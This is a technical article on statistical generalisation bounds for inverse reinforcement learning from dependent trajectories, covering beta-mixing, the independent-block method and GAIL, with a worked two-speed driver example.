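# Generalisation bounds for inverse reinforcement learning from dependent, exponentially mixing trajectories

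## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and why dependence matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the reward is unknown, and the task is to find one under which a competent demonstrator's behaviour makes sense. Rudolf Kalman studied a version of this problem with quadratic costs in 1964, and economists used the idea in the 1970s to infer utilities from choices, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Engineers use IRL when a reward is hard to specify but demonstrations are easy to give. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention robotic manipulation and language model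 alignment in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A generalisation bound limits the error that comes from learning from a finite record. With high probability, the learned object is worse than the best one available by at most an amount that depends on how much data there is. Textbook bounds assume independent observations, but observations of recorded behaviour are rarely independent. A car in heavy traffic at noon is probably still in heavy traffic a minute later, so the second observation adds less information than an independent one would. How much less depends on how quickly the dependence between observations decays over time, and bounds for a single long record usually include that rate explicitly.

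### A driver with two speeds

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a driver chooses each minute whether to drive fast or slowly, on a road that is either clear or dense with traffic. Driving fast tends to get the car past the traffic. If the road is clear now, it will be clear the next minute with probability 0.9 after driving fast and 0.5 after driving slowly; if it is dense now, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Let γ = 0.9.

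A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the driver goes fast 80% of the time on a clear road and 50% of the time on a dense one. The policy and the road together form a Markov chain. A clear minute follows a clear one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and follows a dense one with probability 0.30. Over a long drive, the share of clear minutes approaches 0.30/(0.30 + 0.18) = 0.625, whatever the road was like at the start. The shares 0.625 clear and 0.375 dense are the chain's long-run distribution, also called its invariant or stationary distribution.

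An observer sees only a trajectory, the sequence of road states and speeds. The observer may want to learn the expert policy, which is enough to imitate the driver on this road, or the reward, which might also predict the driver's behaviour on another road. A guarantee must be stated for either the policy or the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, for instance, measure policy error by a divergence between the trajectories that the expert and the learned policy generate, and reward error by a weighted distance between parameters. Fitting the policy directly by supervised learning is called behavioural cloning, and it is often the first stage of an IRL method.

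### Many rewards for one policy

If the driver maximises reward exactly, the data constrain the reward very little. A constant reward makes every action optimal and so accounts for any behaviour whatever. Much of the recent theory therefore assumes entropy regularisation: the expert also earns a bonus for randomness, namely the entropy of the action distribution multiplied by a weight λ, the temperature. The best policy is then unique and has a softmax form. Write V(s) for the best achievable discounted total from state s, bonus included, and Q(s,a) for the total after taking action a there first. Then

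Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')|s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

where s' is the next state. A high temperature flattens the choice towards a coin toss, and as λ falls to zero the policy approaches strict maximisation.

Taking logarithms in the last line gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')|s,a] − V(s), which rearranges into a formula for the reward. The catch is that the observer knows π and does not know V. Cao and colleagues proved that V could be anything. For every function f of the state, the reward

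r(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s')|s,a]

has π as its optimal policy, and no other rewards do. To see why, put this reward into the equations above and try V = f. Then Q(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s), the sum inside the logarithm becomes exp(f(s)/λ) times the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1, and V(s) = f(s) comes back out. Discounting excludes any other solution: the equations force the largest value of V − f to be at most γ times itself, hence at most zero, and force the smallest to be at least zero by the same reasoning.

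Counting unknowns gives the same result. The driver's reward consists of four numbers, one for each pair of state and speed. The policy gives two independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves two free, f(clear) and f(dense).

Here are two members of the family for λ = 1. The left-hand reward has f = 0, so it is just log π. The right-hand reward has f(clear) = 5 and f(dense) = 0.

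| Road and speed | π(a\|s) | Reward with f = 0 | Reward with f = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fast | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.727 |
| Clear, slow | 0.2 | −1.609 | 1.141 |
| Dense, fast | 0.5 | −0.693 | −2.943 |
| Dense, slow | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.143 |

We can check the right-hand column on a clear road by adding the discounted future value to each reward. Driving fast gives Q = 0.727 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.777, and driving slowly gives Q = 1.141 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.391. The logarithm of exp(4.777) + exp(3.391) is 5, which matches the value used for a clear road, and the probability of driving fast is exp(4.777 − 5) = 0.8. On a dense road both speeds have Q = −0.693, so the driver chooses each with probability 0.5, and V is 0.

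The two columns describe different drivers. With f = 0 the driver enjoys speed on an open road and does not consider what follows, while with f = (5, 0) the driver mildly dislikes speed but accepts it to reach clear road. No record of driving on this road, however long, can distinguish them. On a road where speed has no effect on the traffic ahead, the actions differ only in their immediate reward. On a clear stretch of that road, the first driver still goes fast 80% of the time and the second about 40%.

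That is why one wants the reward and not only the policy, and it also suggests a way to remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues showed that observing one demonstrator with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. With one environment the ambiguity remains, but it is harmless for some purposes. The change f(s) − γ E[f(s')|s,a] is an instance of shaping, a change of reward that leaves the optimal policy as it was. When its discounted terms are summed along a trajectory, they cancel in pairs, leaving only f of the starting state. Every policy gains the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies does not depend on f. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that log π suffices for comparing policies when the dynamics and discount factor are fixed, and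 that the exact reward matters for counterfactual dynamics, for other discount factors, or for interpreting the reward itself. An error bound for the reward is therefore meaningful only with a rule that picks one member of the family as the canonical reward.

### Excess risk with independent data

The policy does not have this ambiguity, so we start with its error. Suppose a learner chooses from a class of candidate policies, and each candidate π incurs a loss of −log π(a|s) on every observed pair of state s and action a. The empirical risk is the average loss over the data. The learner cannot compute the population risk, which is the average loss under the long-run distribution of states and expert actions. Excess risk is the population risk of the learned policy minus that of the best policy in the class. If the class contains the expert policy, excess risk under this logarithmic loss equals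 the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learned ones. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity. For example, a learner who concludes that the driver always tosses a coin has an excess risk of 0.120.

Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, derives bounds of this kind from one piece of algebra. The learned policy has the lowest empirical risk, so it can be worse in population only to the extent that empirical and population risks disagree, either at the learned policy or at the best one. It is therefore enough to show that the two risks are close for all candidates at once. For n independent observations, M candidates, and losses confined to an interval of width B, Hoeffding's inequality (which limits how far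 an average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ B √(2 log(2M/δ)/n).

This is the standard 1/√n rate, so four times as much data halves the bound. Suppose the candidates for the driver are the 81 policies whose probability of driving fast in each state is one of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. The smallest action probability, p_min, is then 0.1, which keeps the loss within an interval of width log 9, about 2.2. Without a lower limit like this, a candidate could give probability zero to something the driver did, and its loss would be infinite. At δ = 0.05, the bound needs about 5,400 independent minutes of observation to fall below 0.120 and exclude the coin-tosser, whereas most people would have ruled it out after an hour. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and they are mainly useful for learning how error scales.

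Most useful classes are infinite, so M is replaced by the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to accuracy ε. For example, the 81 grid policies come within 0.05 of every policy whose probabilities of driving fast lie between 0.05 and 0.95. A finer grid for the same two probabilities needs (0.45/ε)² members, and the logarithm of that number grows only like 2 log(1/ε). Belomestny and colleagues assume more generally that the log covering number is at most D log(Λ/ε), where D acts as a count of free parameters and Λ is a constant. Covering the losses to accuracy ε gives the bound above with the covering number in place of M and an extra term of 4ε. Choosing ε near 1/√n gives a rate of √(D log n / n), up to constants.

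A rate of 1/n is possible when the loss differences become less noisy close to the optimum. Van der Laan states this as a Bernstein condition, which requires the variance of the loss difference between a candidate and the best policy to be at most a constant c times the candidate's excess risk. An average of n independent terms fluctuates by roughly √(variance/n), so the excess risk E roughly satisfies E ≤ √(cE/n), which gives E ≤ c/n. A convex class with a strongly convex risk meets the condition if the loss satisfies mild smoothness assumptions. Richer classes still have slower rates than 1/n, because controlling the fluctuations of all their members at once adds to the bound. For functions of d variables with smoothness ν (roughly, ν bounded derivatives) and d < 2ν, the rate is n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)), or n^(−2/3) when ν = d = 2.

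Until recently, excess risk bounds in IRL were usually of order 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list earlier results with this rate and prove a rate of 1/n for rewards linear in known features, where n is the number of whole, independent trajectories.

### How fast a process forgets

The algebra behind these bounds holds for any data, but Hoeffding's inequality needs independent observations, since n copies of one observation carry no more information than a single copy. A real trajectory lies between that extreme and independence. For the driver, the correlation between the road state now and k minutes later is 0.52^k, where 0.52 is the difference between the two probabilities 0.82 and 0.30. Together, these correlations multiply the variance of a long-run average by (1 + 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 3.2. So 10,000 consecutive minutes estimate the share of clear minutes about as precisely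 as 3,160 independent ones, which makes 3,160 the effective sample size for this particular estimate.

Correlations of one quantity are too narrow a basis for a bound that must hold for a whole class of functions. The mixing coefficient β(k) covers every event at once. Let X_0, X_1, … be the recorded process. For a present time m, compare the probability of a future event B, one that concerns only times m + k and later, with its probability given the whole history up to m:

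β(k) = sup_m E[ sup_B |P(B | X_0, …, X_m) − P(B)| ].

The inner supremum is the largest change in any event's probability from conditioning on the history, and the expectation averages this change over histories. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for independent observations. For stationary processes, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011) equivalently defines β(k) as the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability over all events) between the true joint law of past and future and the law under which they are independent.

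In a Markov chain, the future depends on the past only through the present state. If the chain also starts in its long-run distribution, the formula for β(k) simplifies to one that can be computed. *Subgeometric ergodicity and β-mixing* (Meitz and Saikkonen, 2019) gives it as the average, over starting points, of the total variation distance between the distribution k steps later and the long-run distribution. For the driver's four state-action pairs, the next minute is clear with probability 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.1, compared with 0.625 in the long run. Weighting the four gaps by how often each pair occurs gives β(1) = 0.275, and each further minute multiplies the gaps by 0.52. So β(k) = 0.275 × 0.52^(k−1), which falls to 0.02 at five minutes.

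A process is exponentially mixing if β(k) ≤ β_0 exp(−c k^α) for positive constants β_0, c and α. The driver has α = 1; an α below 1 allows slower forgetting. For Markov chains, the condition is closely tied to geometric ergodicity, which means that from almost every starting point the law of the chain approaches the long-run distribution at a geometric rate. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, states that a stationary chain is geometrically ergodic exactly when β(k) falls at least exponentially fast, here with α = 1. The averaging formula makes this plausible, since an average of geometrically shrinking distances should shrink geometrically too. The argument is delicate, however, because the constant in front may vary with the starting point and be very large for some of them. If the chain does not start in its long-run distribution,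 Meitz and Saikkonen also need a moment condition on the initial distribution.

The mixing time τ_mix avoids that difficulty by using a single convergence rate that holds from every starting point. Belomestny and colleagues require that after k steps the total variation distance to the long-run distribution be at most (1/4)^⌊k/τ_mix⌋ from every state and action, where the brackets mean rounding down. This bound falls by a factor of four every τ_mix steps. For the driver, the worst start is slow on a dense road, and τ_mix is 3 minutes. Averaging over starting points gives β(k) ≤ 4 exp(−k log 4/τ_mix) for a chain that starts in its long-run distribution. This is exponential mixing with α = 1 and c = log 4/τ_mix, so a longer mixing time means a smaller c.

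Exponential mixing is a weak requirement for finite chains. Bradley notes that every stationary finite-state chain mixes exponentially fast if it can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle. The exponential rate may still be very small, so that mixing takes a long time. Chains on infinite state spaces can mix at only a polynomial rate, which doesn't meet the definition. A strictly periodic chain never mixes. For example, if the road alternated between clear and dense every minute, observing it once would reveal its state at every later minute, and β(k) would stay at 1/2 for every k. Long-run averages would still converge in that case, so mixing is sufficient for learning from one trajectory but not always necessary.

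### Dependence within and between trajectories

The driver example has so far used a single unending trajectory, but many datasets consist of m separate trajectories of T steps each, with dependence within each trajectory and none between them. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard reductions for this setting. The first treats each trajectory as a single observation, which requires no mixing and gives an effective sample size of m. The second strings the trajectories together and applies a bound for a single mixing process, which gives about mT/τ_mix. For fifty drives of 200 minutes by the two-speed driver, the effective sample sizes are 50 and roughly 3,300, out of 10,000 recorded minutes.

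For some problems, even the division by τ_mix is unnecessary. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) found that in its prediction problem, the error rate matches that of mT independent examples once there are enough chains relative to the dimension of the examples. This holds for chains of any length, whether or not they mix.

Resets make learning possible without mixing. Suppose the road is either clear or dense at the start and never changes. A single trajectory, however long, shows the driver's habits on only one kind of road. Fifty short drives, each with the road condition drawn afresh, almost certainly include both. Shekhtman and colleagues count human dialogue, periodic walking gaits and data from wearable sensors among the processes that do not mix. For such data, the number of separate demonstrations can matter more than their length. But independence between drives is also an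 assumption, and fifty commutes in one week share the same weather and roadworks.

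## Cutting a trajectory into nearly independent blocks

The independent-block method relies on distant parts of a trajectory being nearly independent. It cuts the trajectory into blocks, drops every other block so that the rest are well separated, and treats the remaining blocks as independent, which slightly raises the probability that the bound fails. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, used the method to extend classical uniform convergence results to mixing sequences. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, trace the idea to Sergei Bernstein in 1927. The result is an ordinary bound for independent data, with the number of blocks in place of the number of steps.

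### Replacing blocks with independent copies

Take a trajectory of T steps from a stationary process, here one that starts in its long-run distribution. Cut it into 2μ consecutive blocks of a steps each, so that T = 2aμ (a is now a length and not an action). Keep the odd-numbered blocks and call them Z_1, …, Z_μ. Between any two neighbours there is now a gap of a steps. Next, imagine a second set of blocks, Z̃_1, …, Z̃_μ. Each has the same distribution as its original, including all the dependence among its own a steps, but the blocks are independent of one another. Yu's lemma limits how much the two sets can differ. For every event A that concerns the μ blocks,

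|P((Z_1, …, Z_μ) ∈ A) − P((Z̃_1, …, Z̃_μ) ∈ A)| ≤ (μ − 1) β(a).

The proof replaces the blocks with independent copies one at a time, starting with the last. Once the values of Z_1, …, Z_(μ−1) are fixed, whether A occurs depends only on Z_μ, which begins more than a steps after the end of Z_(μ−1). By the definition of β(k), knowing the earlier blocks changes the probability of any event about Z_μ by at most β(a) on average, so replacing Z_μ changes the probability of A by at most β(a). The same argument applies to Z_(μ−1), then to the block before it, and so on. After μ − 1 replacements all the blocks are independent, and the changes add up to at most (μ − 1) β(a).

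The lemma doesn't require blocks of equal length. In the general version that Mohri and Rostamizadeh quote, the error term depends on the smallest gap between kept blocks. If β(k) never falls, as on a road that stays either clear or dense forever, the lemma still holds but is useless because its right-hand side soon exceeds 1.

### From half the record to all of it

A learner could now throw the even-numbered blocks away and apply a textbook bound to the rest. In practice, though, one fits a policy to the whole trajectory. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, handle this case by using the lemma twice. Let R(π) be the population risk of a candidate policy, R̂(π) its empirical risk over all T steps, and Φ the largest value of R(π) − R̂(π) over the class. The empirical risk is the average of the risks on the odd and the even blocks, so Φ is at most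 the average of Φ_odd and Φ_even, the same quantity computed on each half. If Φ exceeds some ε, then at least one of the halves exceeds ε too. Stationarity gives both halves the same chance of doing so. Therefore

P(Φ > ε) ≤ 2 P(Φ_odd > ε) ≤ 2 P(Φ̃ > ε) + 2(μ − 1) β(a),

where Φ̃ is the value for μ independent blocks. Everything about dependence is now in the last term, and any tool for independent data can deal with Φ̃.

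For a finite class of M candidates, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. The average loss over a block lies in the same interval of width B as a single loss, so each block counts as one bounded observation. Repeating the algebra for independent data gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ B √(2 log(4M/δ′)/μ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1) β(a).

Here μ replaces the n of the independent bound, a factor of 2 inside the logarithm accounts for the two halves, and a penalty for dependence is subtracted from the permitted failure probability δ. If the penalty exceeds δ, there is no bound.

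For infinite classes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh use McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent variables strays from its mean when no single variable can change it much. Replacing one block moves Φ̃ by at most B/μ, so Φ̃ exceeds its mean by ε with probability at most exp(−2με²/B²). The mean itself is at most the Rademacher complexity ℜ_μ, which measures how well the losses in the class can fit random noise. To compute it, attach a random sign to each of μ independent observations, find the loss function in the class whose signed sum is largest in absolute value, and average that value over signs and data, with a factor 2/μ in front. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

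R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + ℜ_μ + B √(log(2/δ′)/(2μ)),

with δ′ as before. A covering number can bound ℜ_μ, or the learner can estimate it from the data by taking one step from each kept block. The estimate doubles the dependence cost to 4(μ − 1) β(a) and triples the last term.

Their proof bounds the mean of Φ̃ by writing each block average as an average over positions within the block, then bounding the whole by the complexity of μ single observations, one per block. The other a − 1 steps of each block therefore do not improve the guarantee.

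R(π) here is the risk on a fresh observation from the long-run distribution, independent of the record. Mohri and Rostamizadeh object that this is unnatural for forecasting, where the test point is the next point of the same series. For example, a record that ends in dense traffic will probably continue in dense traffic. For a test point k steps after the end of the record, the lemma with two blocks bounds the difference in expected loss from the independent case by Bβ(k). In imitation, the learned policy is usually used on a new trajectory, so the independent version is often the relevant one.

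### How long the blocks must be

Longer blocks reduce β(a), but there are fewer of them. Block length is easiest to choose when dependence stops completely after d steps, because blocks of d steps then add no error from dependence. Pouzo (2024), in *Maximal Inequalities for Empirical Processes under General Mixing Conditions*, finds that in this case the data behave like T/d independent observations. He also warns against dismissing d as a constant, because at d = 5 the bound is already more than twice the bound for independent data.

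Under exponential mixing, β(a) ≤ β_0 exp(−c a^α) never reaches zero but soon becomes negligible. Suppose we allow half of δ for dependence. The number of swaps in both halves together is below T, so it is enough to have β(a) ≤ δ/(2T), which holds once

a ≥ ( log(2β_0 T/δ) / c )^(1/α).

The length a depends on T only through a logarithm, because a longer record adds swaps in proportion to its length, while each additional step of separation reduces the error from every swap by a constant factor (when α = 1). Each half then has T/(2a) blocks, which is of order cT/log T, and the error is of order √(log T/(cT)). Apart from the logarithm, this is the standard rate with T multiplied by c or, equivalently, divided by a mixing time. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) choose their blocks in almost the same way. In *Generalization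 for slowly mixing processes*, Maurer (2023) regards the need for more data, by a factor of the mixing time, as the method's main practical limitation, and avoids it for data of simple geometric form.

For the two-speed driver, 5,400 minutes of independent data were enough to rule out the coin-tosser among the 81 candidate policies. With half of δ = 0.05 reserved for dependence, the block bound requires about 6,350 blocks in each half. The driver's dependence on the past fades within minutes, and β(k) is small enough at a block length of 20 minutes. The two halves together therefore require about 250,000 minutes, or nearly six months of continuous driving.

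### A road that rarely changes

A simpler process shows why so much of the data is lost. Suppose a road is either clear or dense, and each minute it switches with probability 0.05, whatever the driver does. In the long run it is clear half the time. If it is clear now, the probability that it is clear k minutes later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^k, because each minute multiplies the gap between this probability and 0.5 by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The distance to the long-run distribution is 0.5 × 0.9^k from either starting point, so β(k) = 0.5 × 0.9^k.

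An observer records T = 10,000 minutes, about a week, and wants a guarantee at δ = 0.05, with at most 0.025 of that coming from dependence between blocks. The dependence term is 2(μ − 1) × 0.5 × 0.9^a, or (μ − 1) × 0.9^a. Blocks of 74 minutes give 67 blocks in each half and a term of 0.027, just over the limit. Blocks of 75 minutes give 66 blocks and a term of 65 × 0.00037 = 0.024, so 75 minutes is the shortest permissible length, and the 10,000 minutes yield 66 observations. The general formula above would give 116 minutes, because it allows for far more swaps than there are. Estimating the complexity from data doubles the dependence term, but lengthening the blocks to 81 minutes is enough to compensate and leaves 61 in each half.

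*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives an explicit formula for two-state chains. It requires β(a) to be at most 1/T, and here it gives blocks of 100 minutes and an effective sample size of 100. That sample size counts all the blocks, including adjacent ones. Yu's lemma covers only blocks with gaps between them, which leaves 50 in each half.

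We can also estimate the share of clear minutes from the same record. The correlation between minutes k apart is 0.9^k, compared with 0.52^k for the two-speed driver, so the variance multiplier rises from 3.2 to 1.9/0.1 = 19. The effective sample size is 10,000/19, or about 526, which is eight times the number of blocks.

For this single average, the block bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed share is at most 0.18 below the true one. The normal approximation with 526 observations gives a margin of 0.036.

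Most of the gap comes from treating a block as a single observation. Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities use only the range of a block's average, and in principle a block could be clear for all 75 minutes or for none, but the average typically varies much less than that. Its variance is 0.055, compared with 0.25 for a single minute, so a block is equivalent to about 4.5 independent minutes and the 66 blocks in one half to about 298. The rest of the gap arises because the proof bounds the error in each half of the record separately and ignores the reduction in error from averaging the two. Together the halves are equivalent to about 526 independent minutes, a little less than twice 298 because neighbouring blocks are correlated.

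Blocking uses 2a = 150 minutes for each observation it counts, while the variance calculation uses 19. The ratio, 7.9, is almost exactly log(1/0.9^75). The variance calculation only sums the correlations as they decay, whereas treating 66 blocks as jointly independent requires gaps long enough for the correlation to fall to 0.9^75 ≈ 0.00037. The permitted dependence is smaller for a longer record, so the ratio grows slowly, reaching about 12 at a million minutes.

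Bernstein's inequality closes part of the gap without changing the blocks. It uses the variance of the observations as well as their range, and with the variance of 0.055 it reduces the margin from 0.18 to about 0.10. Pouzo bases his whole analysis on this quantity, the variance of a sum over one block, which he treats as the natural scale for measuring the size of a function class under dependence.

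With only two states, every function of the current state is a constant plus a multiple of the indicator for "clear", so 526 is correct for the averages of all of them. For this chain, then, the smaller number can't be justified by the need for a learning bound to cover a whole class of functions. The effective sample size does depend on what one wants to estimate. Whether the road switches in a given minute is independent of every earlier minute, so the record contains 9,999 independent observations of the switching probability. The figure of 526 comes from an approximation for long records and assumes that the correlations are known, whereas the block bound holds at every T and needs only an upper limit on β(k).

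### When dependence decays polynomially

If β(k) instead falls like k^(−q) for some q > 0, more separation helps much less. The total error from treating the blocks as independent is of order (T/a) × a^(−q), so the block length a must grow like T^(1/(1+q)) to keep it constant. The table compares the slow road with a process for which β(k) = 0.5/k², again with a total error of at most 0.025.

| Steps T | Block length, β(k) = 0.5 × 0.9^k | Blocks in each half | Block length, β(k) = 0.5/k² | Blocks in each half |
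|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75 | 66 | 59 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 526 | 126 | 396 |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | 4,347 | 272 | 1,838 |

At 10,000 steps the polynomial process has more blocks, because its coefficient, 0.5/k², is smaller than the exponential one over most of the first 60 or so steps. As T grows further, the exponential process gains steadily, because each tenfold increase in T adds 20 steps to its block length but more than doubles that of the polynomial process. For trajectories of moderate length, the constants can therefore matter more than the type of decay.

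In the polynomial case the number of blocks μ grows like T^(q/(1+q)), so a bound of order 1/√μ shrinks like T^(−q/(2(1+q))). For q = 2 that is T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the rate T^(−1/2). The published rates are slower. For classifiers based on kernels (similarity functions between data points), Mohri and Rostamizadeh let the penalty for dependence shrink to zero as T grows and obtain T^(−1/8) for q = 2. For the same q, their stability analysis gives T^(−1/12) for algorithms whose output changes by order 1/T when one training point changes. Both results require q > 1.

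These exponents describe the bounds, not the process. Arcones and Yu (1994), in *Central limit theorems for empirical and U-processes of stationary mixing sequences*, proved a uniform central limit theorem for bounded Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes, a standard family of classes of limited richness, whenever q > 1, so the error over the whole class is of order 1/√T, as it is for independent data. The stability bound is slow partly because its algebra is loose. Its exponent tends to −1/4 instead of −1/2 as q grows, because the concentration step sums over all T points when a sum over μ blocks would be enough.

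The rest has the same explanation as the gap between 66 and 526. When q > 1, the correlations have a finite sum, and the variance of a block average falls like 1/a. The average over μ such blocks then has a variance of order 1/(aμ), which is of order 1/T however long the blocks are. A bound that uses only the range of the block average does not reflect this fall in variance, so longer blocks appear only to weaken it.

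For q below 1, dependence does slow learning, because the correlations may no longer have a finite sum and their total over one block can grow like a^(1−q). With blocks of length T^(1/(1+q)), the variance argument gives an error of order T^(−q/(1+q)), which is Yu's rate for Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes when the mixing coefficients fall slightly faster than k^(−q). Pouzo describes the change as a phase transition, because the rate stays at 1/√T as long as the mixing coefficients have a finite sum and otherwise depends on q. His simplest bound for slow mixing ignores the variance within blocks and again gives T^(−q/(2(1+q))), while a sharper version recovers Yu's exponent. At q = 1/2 the simpler bound gives T^(−1/6) and the sharper one gives T^(−1/3), so the simpler bound's exponent falls short of the 1/2 in 1/√T by twice as much.

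Blocking can also work in some cases where the coefficient never decays. Suppose each new value of a process is half the previous value plus half the result of a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. In binary, the current value lists all past tosses, latest first. Any later value therefore determines the present one exactly, and β(k) = 1 for every k. But the twentieth binary digit barely affects a smooth function, so for a learner with a smooth loss, the dependence fades very quickly. Pouzo replaces β(k) with a weaker coefficient that measures dependence only through functions as smooth as those in the learner's class. For this process, that coefficient falls by about half at every step. Blocks of logarithmic length are again enough, and the error over a sufficiently smooth class is of order √(log T/T).

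## Adversarial imitation under exponential mixing

The block argument works for any class of bounded functions, so it can be applied to rewards instead of losses. Chen and colleagues did this in 2020 to analyse generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an IRL method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Their result was the first they knew of for imitation with function approximation, and few later bounds for adversarial imitation rely on its mixing assumption.

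### Training a policy and a reward against each other

GAIL starts with expert demonstrations and an arbitrary policy. It runs the policy and adjusts a reward function to score the demonstrations higher and the policy's behaviour lower. It then improves the policy under the new reward, and repeats these steps until no available reward function scores the two differently.

Suppose there are n demonstrations of T steps each, and let R be the class of available rewards. Chen and colleagues study the problem

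min_π max_(r∈R) ( Ê[r] − E_π[r] ),

where Ê[r] is the average reward over all nT recorded steps and E_π[r] is the long-run average reward under the policy π. (Ho and Ermon's original version has the logarithmic loss of a classifier in place of this difference.) To measure how close the learned policy is to the expert itself, and not only to the record, they define the reward-class distance

d_R(π, π′) = sup_(r∈R) ( E_π[r] − E_π′[r] ).

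They require the reward class R to contain −r whenever it contains r. The distance is then never negative, and a learner who earns more than the expert under some reward is as far from the expert as one who earns less by the same amount.

The bound assumes that the demonstrations come from a stationary, exponentially mixing chain, with β(k) ≤ β_0 exp(−c k^α), and that every reward lies between −B_r and B_r. Write π* for the expert policy, and suppose the learned policy π̂ comes within ε of the smallest distance to the recorded averages that any candidate policy achieves. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

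d_R(π*, π̂) − inf_π d_R(π*, π) ≤ C B_r √( (log N + log(1/δ)) / (nT/ζ) ) + ε,

where ζ = ( log(β_0 T/δ) / c )^(1/α).

Here C is a constant and N is the covering number of R at accuracy √(ζ/(nT)). The infimum is over the candidate policies and is zero if the expert policy is one of them.

The mixing rate affects the bound only through ζ, which is roughly the length of a block, so nT/ζ acts as the effective sample size. For 100 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, with β_0 = 1, c = 0.1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, ζ is 10 × log(20,000), or about 99. The 100,000 recorded steps therefore have an effective sample size of about 1,010, compared with 100 if each demonstration were treated as one observation.

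### From one trajectory to many

Most of the proof concerns a single trajectory. Let Φ be the largest value, over r in R, of E_π*[r] − Ê[r], the amount by which the average reward in the record falls below the expert's average reward. The excess distance is at most 2Φ + ε, by the same algebra as for excess risk. This assumes the learner's average reward is known exactly, which in practice requires enough simulation.

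Chen and colleagues then bound Φ with the independent-block method. They use 2μ blocks of b steps and estimate the Rademacher complexity from the data, so the penalty for dependence is 4(μ − 1)β(b). A standard integral over covering numbers bounds the complexity. Finally they choose

b = ( log(4β_0 T/δ) / c )^(1/α),

which makes β(b) at most δ/(4T) and keeps the penalty below δ/2. Apart from the 4 inside the logarithm, b is ζ.

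For several trajectories, the proof joins them end to end into one sequence of nT steps. Dependence stops at each join, so joining cannot increase β(k). (Blocks that straddle a join have a different distribution from the others, but cutting each trajectory into blocks separately avoids them.) However, the joined sequence has n times as many blocks, and the proof must swap n times as many dependent blocks for independent ones. The logarithm in the published ζ should therefore contain nT instead of T.

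The penalty has to grow with n in this proof. Because the demonstrations are independent, swaps at the joins add no penalty. This reduces the number of swaps that do add to it in each half from nμ − 1 to n(μ − 1), which is still proportional to n. With b chosen from T alone, the total penalty is about δn/(2b). In the example, b is 113 steps and the penalty is 0.022, within the allowed 0.025. Leaving n out of the choice of b is harmless there only because the formula for b allows for a swap at every step, when there is only one per block. With 1,000 demonstrations the penalty would be 0.22, more than four times δ, and the argument would give no bound.

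Putting nT inside the logarithm fixes this with little loss. In the example, ζ rises from 99 to 145 and the effective sample size falls from 1,010 to 689. Each further tenfold increase in the number of demonstrations adds 23 steps to ζ. Another proof might avoid the extra logarithm, but the error would still scale nearly the same way.

Stationarity is a more awkward assumption for real demonstrations. Many tasks start from a fixed position, and a chain that starts there takes time to approach its long-run distribution. If its distance from that distribution after t steps is at most exp(−0.1t), the expected recorded average can be wrong by up to 0.021 B_r when T = 1,000, and by up to 0.42 B_r when T = 50. More demonstrations don't reduce this error, because they all have the same biased opening.

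### Kernel and neural-network rewards

Chen and colleagues work out the covering number for two kinds of reward. In the first, r(s,a) = θ·g(s,a), where g is a fixed vector of q features, such as random features that approximate a kernel, and the learner adjusts the weights θ. If θ has length at most B_θ and the features satisfy a smoothness condition with constant ρ_g, then moving θ by a small amount changes every reward by at most √2 ρ_g times that amount. It is enough to cover a ball in q dimensions, and the log covering number grows like q times a logarithm. Up to constants, and leaving out the terms in δ and ε, the excess distance is at most

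ρ_g B_θ √( q log(ρ_g B_θ √(nT/ζ)) / (nT/ζ) ).

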